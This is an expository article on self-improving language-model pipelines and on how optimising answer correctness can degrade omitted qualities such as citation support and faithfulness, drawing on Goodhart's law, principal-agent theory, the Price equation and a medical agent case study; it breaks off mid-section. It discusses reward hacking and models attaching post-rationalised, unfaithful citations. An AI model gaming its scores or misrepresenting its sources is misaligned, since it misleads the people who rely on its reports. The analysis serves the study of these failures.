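# Training signals in self-improving language-model pipelines: how optimising one dimension can degrade another

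## Self-improving pipelines and the signals that steer them

A self-improving pipeline is a language-model system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps those that score better. It can change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its prompts, or the code and tools around it. Developers use these pipelines to improve question answering, programming and computer use without tuning everything by hand.

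The score is often narrow. It might count only correct answers, while the people who rely on those answers also want each one to cite a source that supports it, cost little and leak no private data. A dimension is any quality of the output that can be measured separately. An omitted dimension is one that people care about but that plays no part in steering the changes. As the score rises, an omitted dimension may fall, hold steady or rise, and the score alone doesn't show which.

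*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the Gödel Machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Today's pipelines don't prove that a change is an improvement. They run the changed system on a sample of tasks and compare scores, so the choice of what to score matters a great deal.

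### The loop and its three forms

In each round of the loop, the pipeline runs the current system on a set of tasks and scores the outputs. An optimiser then proposes a change. The optimiser is either a training algorithm that updates weights or a language model that rewrites prompts or code. The pipeline tests the changed system, then keeps or discards the change.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts this into symbols for agents, systems in which a model takes actions and uses tools. Let Aₖ be the agent after k rounds and c a proposed modification. If c passes validation, the next agent is Aₖ ⊕ c, which is Aₖ with c applied; otherwise it remains Aₖ. Adopting c is reliable when J(Aₖ ⊕ c) > J(Aₖ), where J is the average reward the agent would earn on the tasks that users bring. The reward is a single number between 0 and 1 for each task and output, so reliability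 reflects only what that number measures. If the reward doesn't measure citation quality, a change that fixes a few answers and spoils every citation counts as a reliable improvement.

Training the weights changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. In a self-improving pipeline, these can be the model's own past outputs, after a filter has removed those that fail its checks. The model learns from everything in the outputs that remain, so if the filter checks only the answers, the model also learns to imitate any careless citations that get through.

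Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward instead of examples. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm scores the attempts relative to each other. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer.

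Prompt rewriting does not change the model's weights. In a reflective prompt optimiser such as *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads records of earlier attempts and tries to write a better prompt. The new prompt stays in the pool only if it raises the average score on a small batch of tasks.

Some pipelines go further and rewrite the harness: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) dates the field's shift towards harnesses to 2026. In the *Self-Harness* loop (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent works through a set of tasks and an evaluator groups the failed runs by cause. The agent's model then reads those groups and proposes several small edits to its own harness. The pipeline tests each edit on two sets of tasks: one whose failures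 the model has seen and one whose records it never sees. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the loop raised one model's pass rate on the unseen set from 23.8% to 38.1%.

Ren and colleagues recognise only two forms, since they count prompts as part of the harness, which they call the scaffold. Treating prompts as a separate form is still useful, because an optimiser that can edit only prompts can add an instruction to cite better but cannot add code that checks the citations. Some pipelines mix the forms. *Evo²* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the outcomes of harness edits become training data for the weights of the model that proposes the next edits.

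### Where a dimension can enter the signal

The training signal is everything that determines what counts as better during optimisation. It has four parts, and a dimension such as citation support can appear in any of them.

| Part | What it is | How citation support could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number attached to an output or a version | Points for citations that back the claim |
| Written instruction | What the model or the optimiser reads about the goal | "Cite a source for every claim" |
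| Feedback | Comments, error messages and records of runs that the optimiser reads | A note that names an unsupported claim |
| Acceptance rule | The test a change must pass to survive | No change may lower citation support |

Not every pipeline has all four parts in a rich form. GRPO, for example, learns from a numerical reward and does not use written comments. Where the parts are separate, they often give weight to different things.

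In *Self-Harness*, the model that proposes edits is instructed to keep them minimal and preserve unrelated behaviour, but the acceptance rule has no term for either. It compares pass rates on two task sets and accepts an edit if neither rate falls and at least one rises. The rule would therefore accept a sprawling edit that raised one pass rate without lowering the other.

Feedback can also steer optimisation towards a particular dimension. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet retrieved. An optimiser can use such a list to write a prompt that improves the search for evidence, even if the score measures only the final answer. The score and the acceptance rule then determine whether the pipeline keeps the improvement.

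The reverse arrangement keeps a dimension out of the goal and puts it in the acceptance rule. *RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026), a small independent project, defines such a rule for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A candidate configuration may replace the current one only if it is demonstrably cheaper or faster and the lower confidence bound on its change in quality stays above −δ, where δ is a loss the developers declared tolerable beforehand. On HotpotQA, the rule blocked a candidate that saved resources because its answer quality had fallen by more than the margin. Such a rule limits the loss of quality without rewarding improvement.

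Acceptance rules can also fail on the one dimension they cover. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines that edit a written skill document and keep any edit that improves the average validation score. An edit that solves five new items and breaks four old ones passes this test. With one model on OfficeQA, an office-document benchmark, the accepted edits broke 42.8% of the items the system had already solved. The replacement rule compares the old and new versions item by item and accepts an edit only if wins outnumber losses by a statistically significant margin. When wins and losses are weighted equally, eight wins and no losses is significant, but five wins and three losses is not. With this rule, the share of already solved items that accepted edits broke fell from 42.8% to zero.

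These losses are across test items, though, not across dimensions. The rule in *SAGE* still depends on one yes-or-no verdict per item. If that verdict concerns only the answer, an edit that fixed eight answers, broke none and ruined the citations on all the other items would pass at the same setting.

### Correctness, support and faithfulness

Answer correctness is whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Evidence attribution means stating which sources the output's claims rest on, usually with citations. Citation support is whether the cited source backs the claim, and citation faithfulness is whether the model actually relied on that source.

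The literature uses these words inconsistently. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citation support "citation correctness", while *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for something close to support. Its system analyses the logs of a help service for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. It checks each claim in an answer against evidence retrieved afresh for that claim ("correctness") and against the passages the model originally received ("faithfulness"). An answer that passes only the first check contains true information that the model did not get from those passages.

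Wallat and colleagues illustrate the distinctions with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. Adding a third document, an outdated handbook that gives the capital as Bonn, makes all four combinations of answer and citation possible.

| Output | Answer | Citation | Outcome-only reward |
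|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, citing document 1 | Right | Supported | 1 |
| Berlin, citing document 2 | Right | Unsupported | 1 |
| Bonn, citing document 3 | Wrong | Supported | 0 |
| Bonn, citing document 2 | Wrong | Unsupported | 0 |

Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can have a good citation if the source is false. The Bonn answer that cites the handbook is an example, and a reader could follow its citation and find the error. The Berlin answer that cites the nightlife page is correct, but that page does not support it.

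The last column gives each output's score under an outcome-only reward. Suppose a model makes twelve attempts under GRPO. Six answer Berlin, three of them citing document 1 and three citing document 2, and the other six answer Bonn. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every Berlin attempt has an advantage of +1 and every Bonn attempt −1. Training therefore reinforces the nightlife citation as strongly as the good one. If all twelve attempts answered Berlin, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing about citing from the group, however much the citations differed.

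The top row of the table can be divided further by faithfulness. A model might have taken its answer from document 1, or it might have drawn the answer from its training and then searched for a supporting document. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also describes how a model can answer from memory and attach a plausible, or even correct, citation that played no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Checking the text can show whether the document supports the statement, but testing causation requires an intervention, such as planting a statement in a document and watching whether the citation follows it. In Wallat and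 colleagues' experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

### Gaps that exist before any optimisation

Several studies have measured both answers and citations in systems that were not being optimised at the time. These studies can show that the two dimensions are separable, but showing that optimising one harms the other would require measuring both before and after the optimisation.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. The model answered 53.53% of them correctly, while its average citation fidelity was 71.55%. Citation fidelity is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between the titles of the articles the model cited and the titles the benchmark lists as holding the supporting facts. So this system was better at finding the evidence than at answering. The averages also show that some wrong answers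 had at least partly correct citations, because even if every right answer had perfect citations, the wrong answers would need an average fidelity of about 39% to produce the overall 71.55%.

The size of the gap is less informative because both measures are imperfect. Fidelity only approximates citation support, since a cited title can match the list even when the passage does not support the claim. Answer accuracy is measured by string matching after light clean-up, which marks some correct paraphrases as wrong. Faizan and Alharthi also write that the two measures do not move together when the model or the retrieval depth changes, but they report full results for only one configuration, which is not enough to establish this claim.

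Faizan and Alharthi examined one question more closely, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right two articles. They then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time, and regenerated the answer. Removing one of the cited articles changed the output comparatively little, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed it noticeably. This looks like a citation that is supported but not faithful, though the evidence is thin. The average effect was 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording, and the measure may have picked up rephrasing more than reliance on the documents.

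*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite mismatch, good answers with poor evidence. It tested 20 models that read images as well as text on 1,897 questions about PDF documents. The models had to answer each question and mark the region of the page that held their evidence. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B received a full score for its answer, but the regions it had marked were blank or incomplete.

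A stricter score in the same study credits an output only if a judge model gives the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the evidence also passes. The evidence passes if the judge finds that it supports the answer or if the marked regions cover at least 60% of the crucial evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 on answers and 59.0 on this combined test. These two scores are not directly comparable, because the first is an average mark and the second is a pass rate, so it is safer to compare models on the same score. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus all had answer scores between 85.9 and 87.1, but their combined scores were 76.0, 59.0 and 17.5. For these three models, the answer scores gave almost no information about the quality of the evidence. Poorly drawn boxes explain little of this, since they accounted for 1% to 5% of failures, while citing the wrong page or the wrong element of the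 page accounted for 35% to 52%.

In CiteVQA, however, answers tended to improve with evidence quality once it exceeded about 30 points out of 100. When Ma and colleagues gave four of the models only the pages that held the evidence, answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This is a reason to expect that answer quality and evidence quality can sometimes improve together.

Both of these benchmarks compare different measures of the same outputs. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changed one setting, the size of the text blocks that a model could cite, and measured the effect on both its answers and its citations. The blocks ranged from one sentence to 32, and the model always saw the full document. The study tested four models on 585 questions, without training them, and used a judge model to rate the results.

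| Model | Change in citation F1 | Change in answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | +27.8% | −2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +58.8% | +0.3% |
| Llama-70B | +25.5% | +0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +18.2% | +4.4% |

Compared with single-sentence blocks, the block size that gave each model its best citations improved attribution by 18% to 59% in relative terms, while correctness barely changed. Choosing the best size in hindsight inflates these gains somewhat. When Wang and colleagues chose a size for each task using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, citation F1 still rose by 16% to 30%.

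A more serious worry is that larger blocks are easier to cite correctly, since a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues respond that citation recall, which measures whether all the cited text together supports the claim, has no such bias and peaked below the largest block size in 15 of 16 comparisons. Lenient scoring is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, but it could still have inflated the gains, because F1 is calculated partly from precision.

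Even choosing among finished systems can favour one dimension at the expense of another. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared combinations of RAG techniques on two measures, the quality of the retrieved documents and whether those documents supported the claims in the answer. The most important techniques differed between the two measures. Reordering the search results was among the most important for retrieval quality, while expanding the query was among the most important for support. A developer who chooses a configuration on retrieval quality alone can therefore end up with answers that the documents support poorly.

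## Why a dimension left out of the objective can fall, hold steady or rise

Suppose an agent can make ten tool calls per question. It spends x of them searching for the answer and the other 10 − x checking its citations. Each search has a 20% chance of finding the answer, and each check has a 30% chance of finding a passage that supports the answer. If the calls succeed or fail independently, accuracy is 1 − 0.8^x and citation support is 1 − 0.7^(10−x). These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the score determines the way the agent divides its calls.

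| What the score counts | Searches (x) | Accuracy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 10 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Accuracy and support equally | 5 | 0.672 | 0.832 |

When the objective counts only accuracy, the best way to divide ten calls between searches and checks is to use all ten for searches. The tenth search adds less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. Using that call for a check would add 30 points of support, but the objective doesn't count support. For someone who values accuracy and support equally, ten searches is the worst of the eleven possible splits.

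### Competition for a limited resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the state of the world, s, as a list of L attributes, and people's utility, U, rises with each of them. The optimiser instead maximises a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. Possible states must satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one uses resources that could have gone to another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. In the tool-call example, L is 2, J is 1, the resource is the ten calls, and support cannot go below zero.

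They prove in Theorem 1 that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute ended above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. The new state would be possible and score higher on the proxy, so the optimisation had not yet reached the proxy's best state.

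The result depends on these assumptions:

- Lowering an omitted attribute always frees something that can raise a covered one.
- The proxy keeps rising as a covered attribute rises, however high it already is.
- The proxy and the constraint change without jumps.
- The optimiser continues until it reaches the best possible proxy value, and the proxy stays the same throughout.
- Nothing restricts how far the system can move from its starting point.

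Overall utility can rise even when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true utility. The constraint is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Optimising happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Total utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2.

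Total utility can also rise and then fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100. When the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, utility increases at first, levels off and then drops. The highest possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the state that maximises the proxy has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero, for a utility of 14.1.

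Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility becomes arbitrarily large. One is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth points out that the theorem also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. It therefore does not apply to a utility made up of percentages such as accuracy and support, because percentages are bounded.

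Neth proposes a condition that works for such cases. Fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than at the start if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The condition holds for a doctor who would rather keep the current system than have a more accurate one with no supported citations, but it may not hold for a quiz player who wants only the right answer.

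Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive two remedies from the model. They show that any gain on the proxy is a gain in utility if the optimiser has to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy values the covered attributes as people do. They also prove that people can reach the best possible state by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy covers, with the others again held constant. Neth objects that both methods require people to measure or control the omitted attributes, which were often left out because they were hard to measure.

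An objective that rewards every attribute can still lead to a bad result if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the set of possible states is bounded, each point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is the best state for some objective that rewards every attribute. In the tool-call example, a score that gives accuracy 95% of the weight and support 5% still favours ten searches and no checks. Support needs just over 8% of the weight before even one check is worthwhile. The theorem establishes that such bad objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

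### Effort that shifts towards what is measured

Economists reached a more flexible result thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when only some are measurable. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests covered.

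Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on the measured task and t₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. The teacher's personal cost is c(t₁, t₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, so the teacher puts effort into the unmeasured task until a little more would start to feel costly. At that point the derivative of c with respect to t₂ is zero. Differentiating this condition shows how unmeasured effort responds when pay draws more effort into the measured task:

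dt₂/dt₁ = −c₁₂ / c₂₂

Here c₂₂ is positive, because each extra hour on a task costs more than the last. Whether unmeasured effort rises or falls therefore depends on c₁₂, which measures how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. If the tasks are substitutes, c₁₂ is positive and unmeasured effort falls. If they are complements, for example because preparing a lesson on basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, c₁₂ is negative and unmeasured effort rises. If c₁₂ is zero, unmeasured effort stays the same.

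Let v₁ and v₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. If the first task is measured perfectly, the best pay rate for it is v₁ − v₂c₁₂/c₂₂, which is below v₁ when the tasks are substitutes and above v₁ when they are complements. If a builder can shift effort freely between finishing on time and working carefully, and the job is worthless without careful work, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed.

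Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A pipeline could similarly reserve some calls for a separate citation checker, so that the search for answers could not use them up.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this work to AI rewards. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. It is much easier to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly than for cooperating with other drivers. They conclude that a weaker reward for speed may sometimes produce better driving overall. They also argue that incomplete rewards are routine, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance or implement every reward they would like.

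The analogy is limited because a teacher's cost function reflects fatigue and enjoyment, which the economic model's equations do not include for a language model. A language model's tasks more likely compete for tool calls, output length or room in the prompt. Whether answering and citing are substitutes or complements therefore has to be measured in the pipeline rather than inferred from the economics.

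*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economic model to AI systems. Output quality has N dimensions, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, and each dimension's quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. If people give a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the system behaves as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the goals the model has already absorbed. An omitted dimension has r = 0, so its weight is only (1 − λ)w.

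Omitted dimensions therefore have the lowest weight relative to what people want. Wang and Huang prove that they receive no more effort than in the ideal allocation, and usually less. In the tool-call example, suppose people value accuracy and support equally, the evaluation covers only accuracy, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for support, and the best split is seven searches and three checks. Accuracy is 0.790. Support is 0.657, compared with 0.832 in the ideal split.

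Support with three checks is below the ideal, but it can still be higher than it was at the start. An agent that previously made one check per question had support of 0.3, so moving to three checks would more than double it. A larger budget can also raise support. With twenty calls and the same weights, the agent would make thirteen searches and seven checks, and support would rise to 0.918. This is still below the 0.960 it would reach with the ideal split, which has nine checks.

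Wang and Huang describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving what people wanted, as a structural result of finite evaluation. Their proof assumes that each dimension needs its own effort. They acknowledge that effort on a scored dimension can also improve a related omitted one. They argue, but do not prove, that this would reduce the distortion without removing it.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools, because each interacting pair of tools creates a new dimension to evaluate. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and twenty create at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions evaluated approaches zero. But this calculation counts all dimensions equally, and an evaluation could cover a tiny share of them and still include the few that matter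 most. Wang and Huang suggest testing the prediction by giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

### When improving one dimension helps another

In the tool-call example, searching for the answer does not improve the citations. In practice, a search might also find a supporting passage. Suppose each search multiplies by r the chance that the citation remains unsupported, while each check still multiplies it by 0.7. The probability of support after x searches and 10 − x checks is then 1 − r^x × 0.7^(10−x). Moving from five searches to ten lowers this probability if r is above 0.7, leaves it unchanged if r equals 0.7, and raises it if r is below 0.7.

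| Effect of a search (r) | Support at 5 searches | Support at 10 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 0.832 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.651 |
| 0.7 (as useful as a check) | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 0.6 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

Searches and checks compete for calls in every row. Support falls only if a search does less for it than the check it replaces.

The same comparison applies to training a model with millions or billions of weights. Let θ be the list of weights, A(θ) the dimension that training improves and B(θ) an omitted one. The gradient ∇A is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise A fastest. If training takes a small step of size η in that direction, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in B:

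B(θ + η∇A) − B(θ) ≈ η ∇A·∇B

The product ∇A·∇B is positive if the angle between the directions that improve A and B is less than 90°, zero if it is exactly 90° and negative if it is greater. Suppose a toy model has two weights, ∇A is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. If ∇B is (1, 1), the product is 3 and B rises by about 0.03. If ∇B is (1, −2), the product is zero and B holds steady. If ∇B is (−1, 1), the product is −1 and B falls by about 0.01.

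This formula works even though each citation is either supported or not, because B can be the average support rate across the model's possible outputs, which changes smoothly with the weights. Training algorithms often adjust the raw gradient before taking a step, in which case the direction of the actual step replaces ∇A in the product.

The approximation holds only for small steps. If B is at a local peak, its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change, but B falls slightly because the peak is curved. The gradients also change during training. A model might first become more accurate by reading its sources better, which improves its citations, and later by learning shortcuts that don't improve them. The sign of the effect on B, if measured at the start of training, may therefore be wrong by the end.

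### Loops that keep or discard changes

For a pipeline that tests one proposed change per round, let ΔB be the effect that the proposal would have on B. Let a be 1 if the pipeline accepts the proposal and 0 if it rejects it, so that B changes by a × ΔB in that round. The definition of covariance then gives the expected change:

E[aΔB] = p × E[ΔB] + Cov(a, ΔB)

Here E means the average over possible proposals, and p is the share that the pipeline accepts. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if accepted proposals tend to be better for B than rejected ones. The other term, p × E[ΔB], is drift, the change that proposals would bring even if acceptance were unrelated to B.

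Suppose the optimiser's proposals lower citation support by 0.5 points on average, perhaps because new instructions crowd out the one about citations. The pipeline accepts 40% of them. If acceptance is unrelated to citation support, support falls by 0.2 points per round, although nothing in the score works against citations. Now suppose accepted proposals raise support by 0.25 points on average and rejected ones lower it by 1 point. The average proposal still lowers support by 0.5 points, but selection adds 0.3 points per round, so support rises by 0.1 instead of falling by 0.2.

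For a pipeline that maintains a pool of versions, the matching result is the Price equation, which George Price developed to describe evolution. Let zᵢ be the citation support of version i, and wᵢ its number of descendants divided by the average number, so that w averages 1. Let Δzᵢ be the average difference between its descendants' support and its own. The new generation's average support is E[w(z + Δz)], and the old average is E[z]. Because w averages 1, E[wz] − E[z] is the covariance of w and z, so the change in the average is:

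Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls the covariance "selection bias" and E[wΔz] "transmission bias". In a pipeline, transmission bias is the drift that edits introduce, weighted towards versions that leave more descendants. If descendants always had the same support as their parents, only the covariance would remain, as *The Price Equation Program* shows. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the equation from natural selection to learning algorithms.

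If proposals are small random changes to numerical settings, equally likely in every direction, then drift is zero to a first approximation, and the covariance between a proposal's effects on A and B is proportional to ∇A·∇B. A keep-or-discard loop that optimises A should therefore move B in the same direction as gradient training on A would.

A language model's proposals are not random in this way. It may habitually write longer prompts, add retries or simplify instructions, and each habit can contribute to drift. Written instructions can change this. For example, telling the optimiser to preserve citations can improve the average proposal even when the acceptance rule counts only correct answers. Drift matters most when the test is noisy. If luck largely determines which proposals pass, selection has little effect on B, but every accepted proposal still has its side effects.

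Only some correlations between A and B are relevant. *Price's equation made clear* explains that a covariance in the Price equation represents selection only when one of its two variables is reproductive success. Even if more accurate finished models cite better, the edits that raise accuracy in a particular pipeline could still damage citations. To separate selection from drift, developers would need to measure citation support for both rejected and accepted proposals.

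### Lucky answers under an outcome-only reward

The same covariance appears in reinforcement learning. As the Berlin example showed, GRPO with an outcome-only reward gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a correct answer that the source supports. The update may still raise their probabilities by different amounts, because it also depends on how the weights produce each attempt, but the reward does not cause that difference.

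Support can still change if it is correlated with correctness. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question. Five have supported citations, and four of those are correct. Of the other five, one is correct. Half the attempts are correct, as in the Berlin example, so each correct one again has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The supported attempts have an average advantage of +0.6, and the unsupported ones −0.6. Training therefore tends to increase support, even though the reward does not measure it.

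In general, let q be the share of attempts with support, pₛ the accuracy of supported attempts and pᵤ the accuracy of unsupported ones. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of supported attempts is:

(1 − q)(pₛ − pᵤ) / σ

If each attempt's probability changed in proportion to its advantage, support would change in proportion to q(1 − q)(pₛ − pᵤ)/σ, where the numerator is the covariance between reward and support. A lucky guess receives full credit, but over many attempts training makes guessing less likely if guesses are usually wrong.

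*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) judges the written reasoning and the answer separately, each as correct or incorrect, but only the answer determines the reward. It argues that training on this reward can still make correct reasoning more common if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

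The effect reverses when shortcuts are more accurate. A model might remember many answers from its original training but make mistakes when reading long documents. If it answers correctly more often from memory than from sources, the outcome-only reward favours memory, and support may fall. When supported and unsupported attempts are equally accurate, the reward favours neither.

### Stopping early, staying close and using up slack

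Real training usually stops long before the endpoint in Theorem 1. Suppose the agent in the first example starts with three searches and seven checks, and training on accuracy stops at six searches and four checks. Accuracy rises from 0.488 to 0.738, while support falls from 0.918 to 0.760. Full optimisation would reduce support to zero. Neth recommends stopping when true utility starts to decline, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but the decline is difficult to notice if no one is checking the citations.

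Many reinforcement-learning methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version. They subtract from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original ones. If training could set these probabilities freely, the best solution would multiply each output's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is its reward, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the probabilities of all correct answers would rise by the same factor. The share of correct answers with supported citations would therefore stay the same.

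The ten attempts described earlier can also represent the original model's probabilities. Five of the ten have support, including four of the five correct ones. With β at 0.5, the overall share with support rises to about 73%, and as β approaches zero it approaches 80%. If only one of the five correct attempts had support, the share would instead approach 20%. The share doesn't fall to zero in either case because a yes-or-no reward has a maximum, so dropping the citation can't earn more on a question the model already answers correctly. This violates Theorem 1's assumption that giving up an omitted attribute always allows a higher score. Actual training changes weights that many questions share, so its results can differ from this ideal solution.

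A KL penalty is less reliable when rewards have no ceiling. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes an earlier proof about heavy-tailed rewards, where extremely high values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. It shows that there is always a policy that gets an arbitrarily high score with a small penalty, even though its true value is low. The proof does not apply to a reward that is always 0 or 1, because such a reward has no heavy tail.

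Majka and El-Mhamdi study Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), distinguished a weak form, where pushing the measure further does not help the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form occurs depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. That paper treated the goal and the discrepancy as independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and modelled optimisation as selecting outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

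Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the score disappears. By their formula, if accuracy and support follow bell curves with the same spread and a correlation of −0.3, support falls by about 0.3 points for each point that strict selection adds to accuracy, so their sum still rises by about 0.7. With a positive correlation, both rise.

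In another example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and at one setting, doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter. Thinner tails make the fall faster, the opposite of what happens when the goal and discrepancy are independent. The outcome therefore depends on how the two quantities are related, not only on the shape of the tails.

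Theorem 1 also describes a system that already uses every resource efficiently, but a new agent may waste much of its budget. Suppose it makes two searches, two checks and six pointless repeat calls. Training on accuracy can first turn the six repeat calls into searches, which raises accuracy from 0.36 to 0.832 and leaves support at 0.51. After that, any further search has to replace a check. If training also teaches the agent to read its search results more carefully, support can rise during the first stage and fall during the second. In measurements of trained agents, a medical retrieval agent's citations got worse as its accuracy rose, while a database agent made better use of evidence under a correctness-only reward.

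## A medical retrieval agent whose citations worsened as its accuracy rose

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical question-answering agent in three ways and measured its answers and citations each time. An outcome-only reward made the agent more accurate than imitation training alone, but nearly doubled the share of claims without a supporting citation. A reward that also covered citations maintained the accuracy and cut that share to under 5%.

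The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It alternates between reasoning and searching, and can search clinical guidelines, drug labels, abstracts of biomedical papers, and a database of linked facts about drugs and diseases. Each search result gets a number. After searching, the agent writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite at least one numbered result, and then answers the question.

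### Three versions of one agent

The first version learned by SFT from examples that two other models produced. GPT-4o planned what to look up for 50,000 medical questions, and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the agent's own family, ran the searches and wrote the evidence summaries and answers. A filter kept the 38,000 examples that had a correct answer, working searches and an average support score above 0.65. The support score came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Because the filter checked evidence as well as answers, the citations in the agent's training examples were mostly sound.

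The other two versions started from the SFT version and went through 1,000 steps of GRPO on a separate set of 12,000 questions, with eight attempts per question. One had an outcome-only reward, while the other had the full reward, which also scored the evidence summary and the searches.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on four medical benchmarks. They tested the evidence summaries on 800 questions, 200 from each benchmark. For each question, three physicians read a shared set of retrieved documents and listed the claims a good summary should contain.

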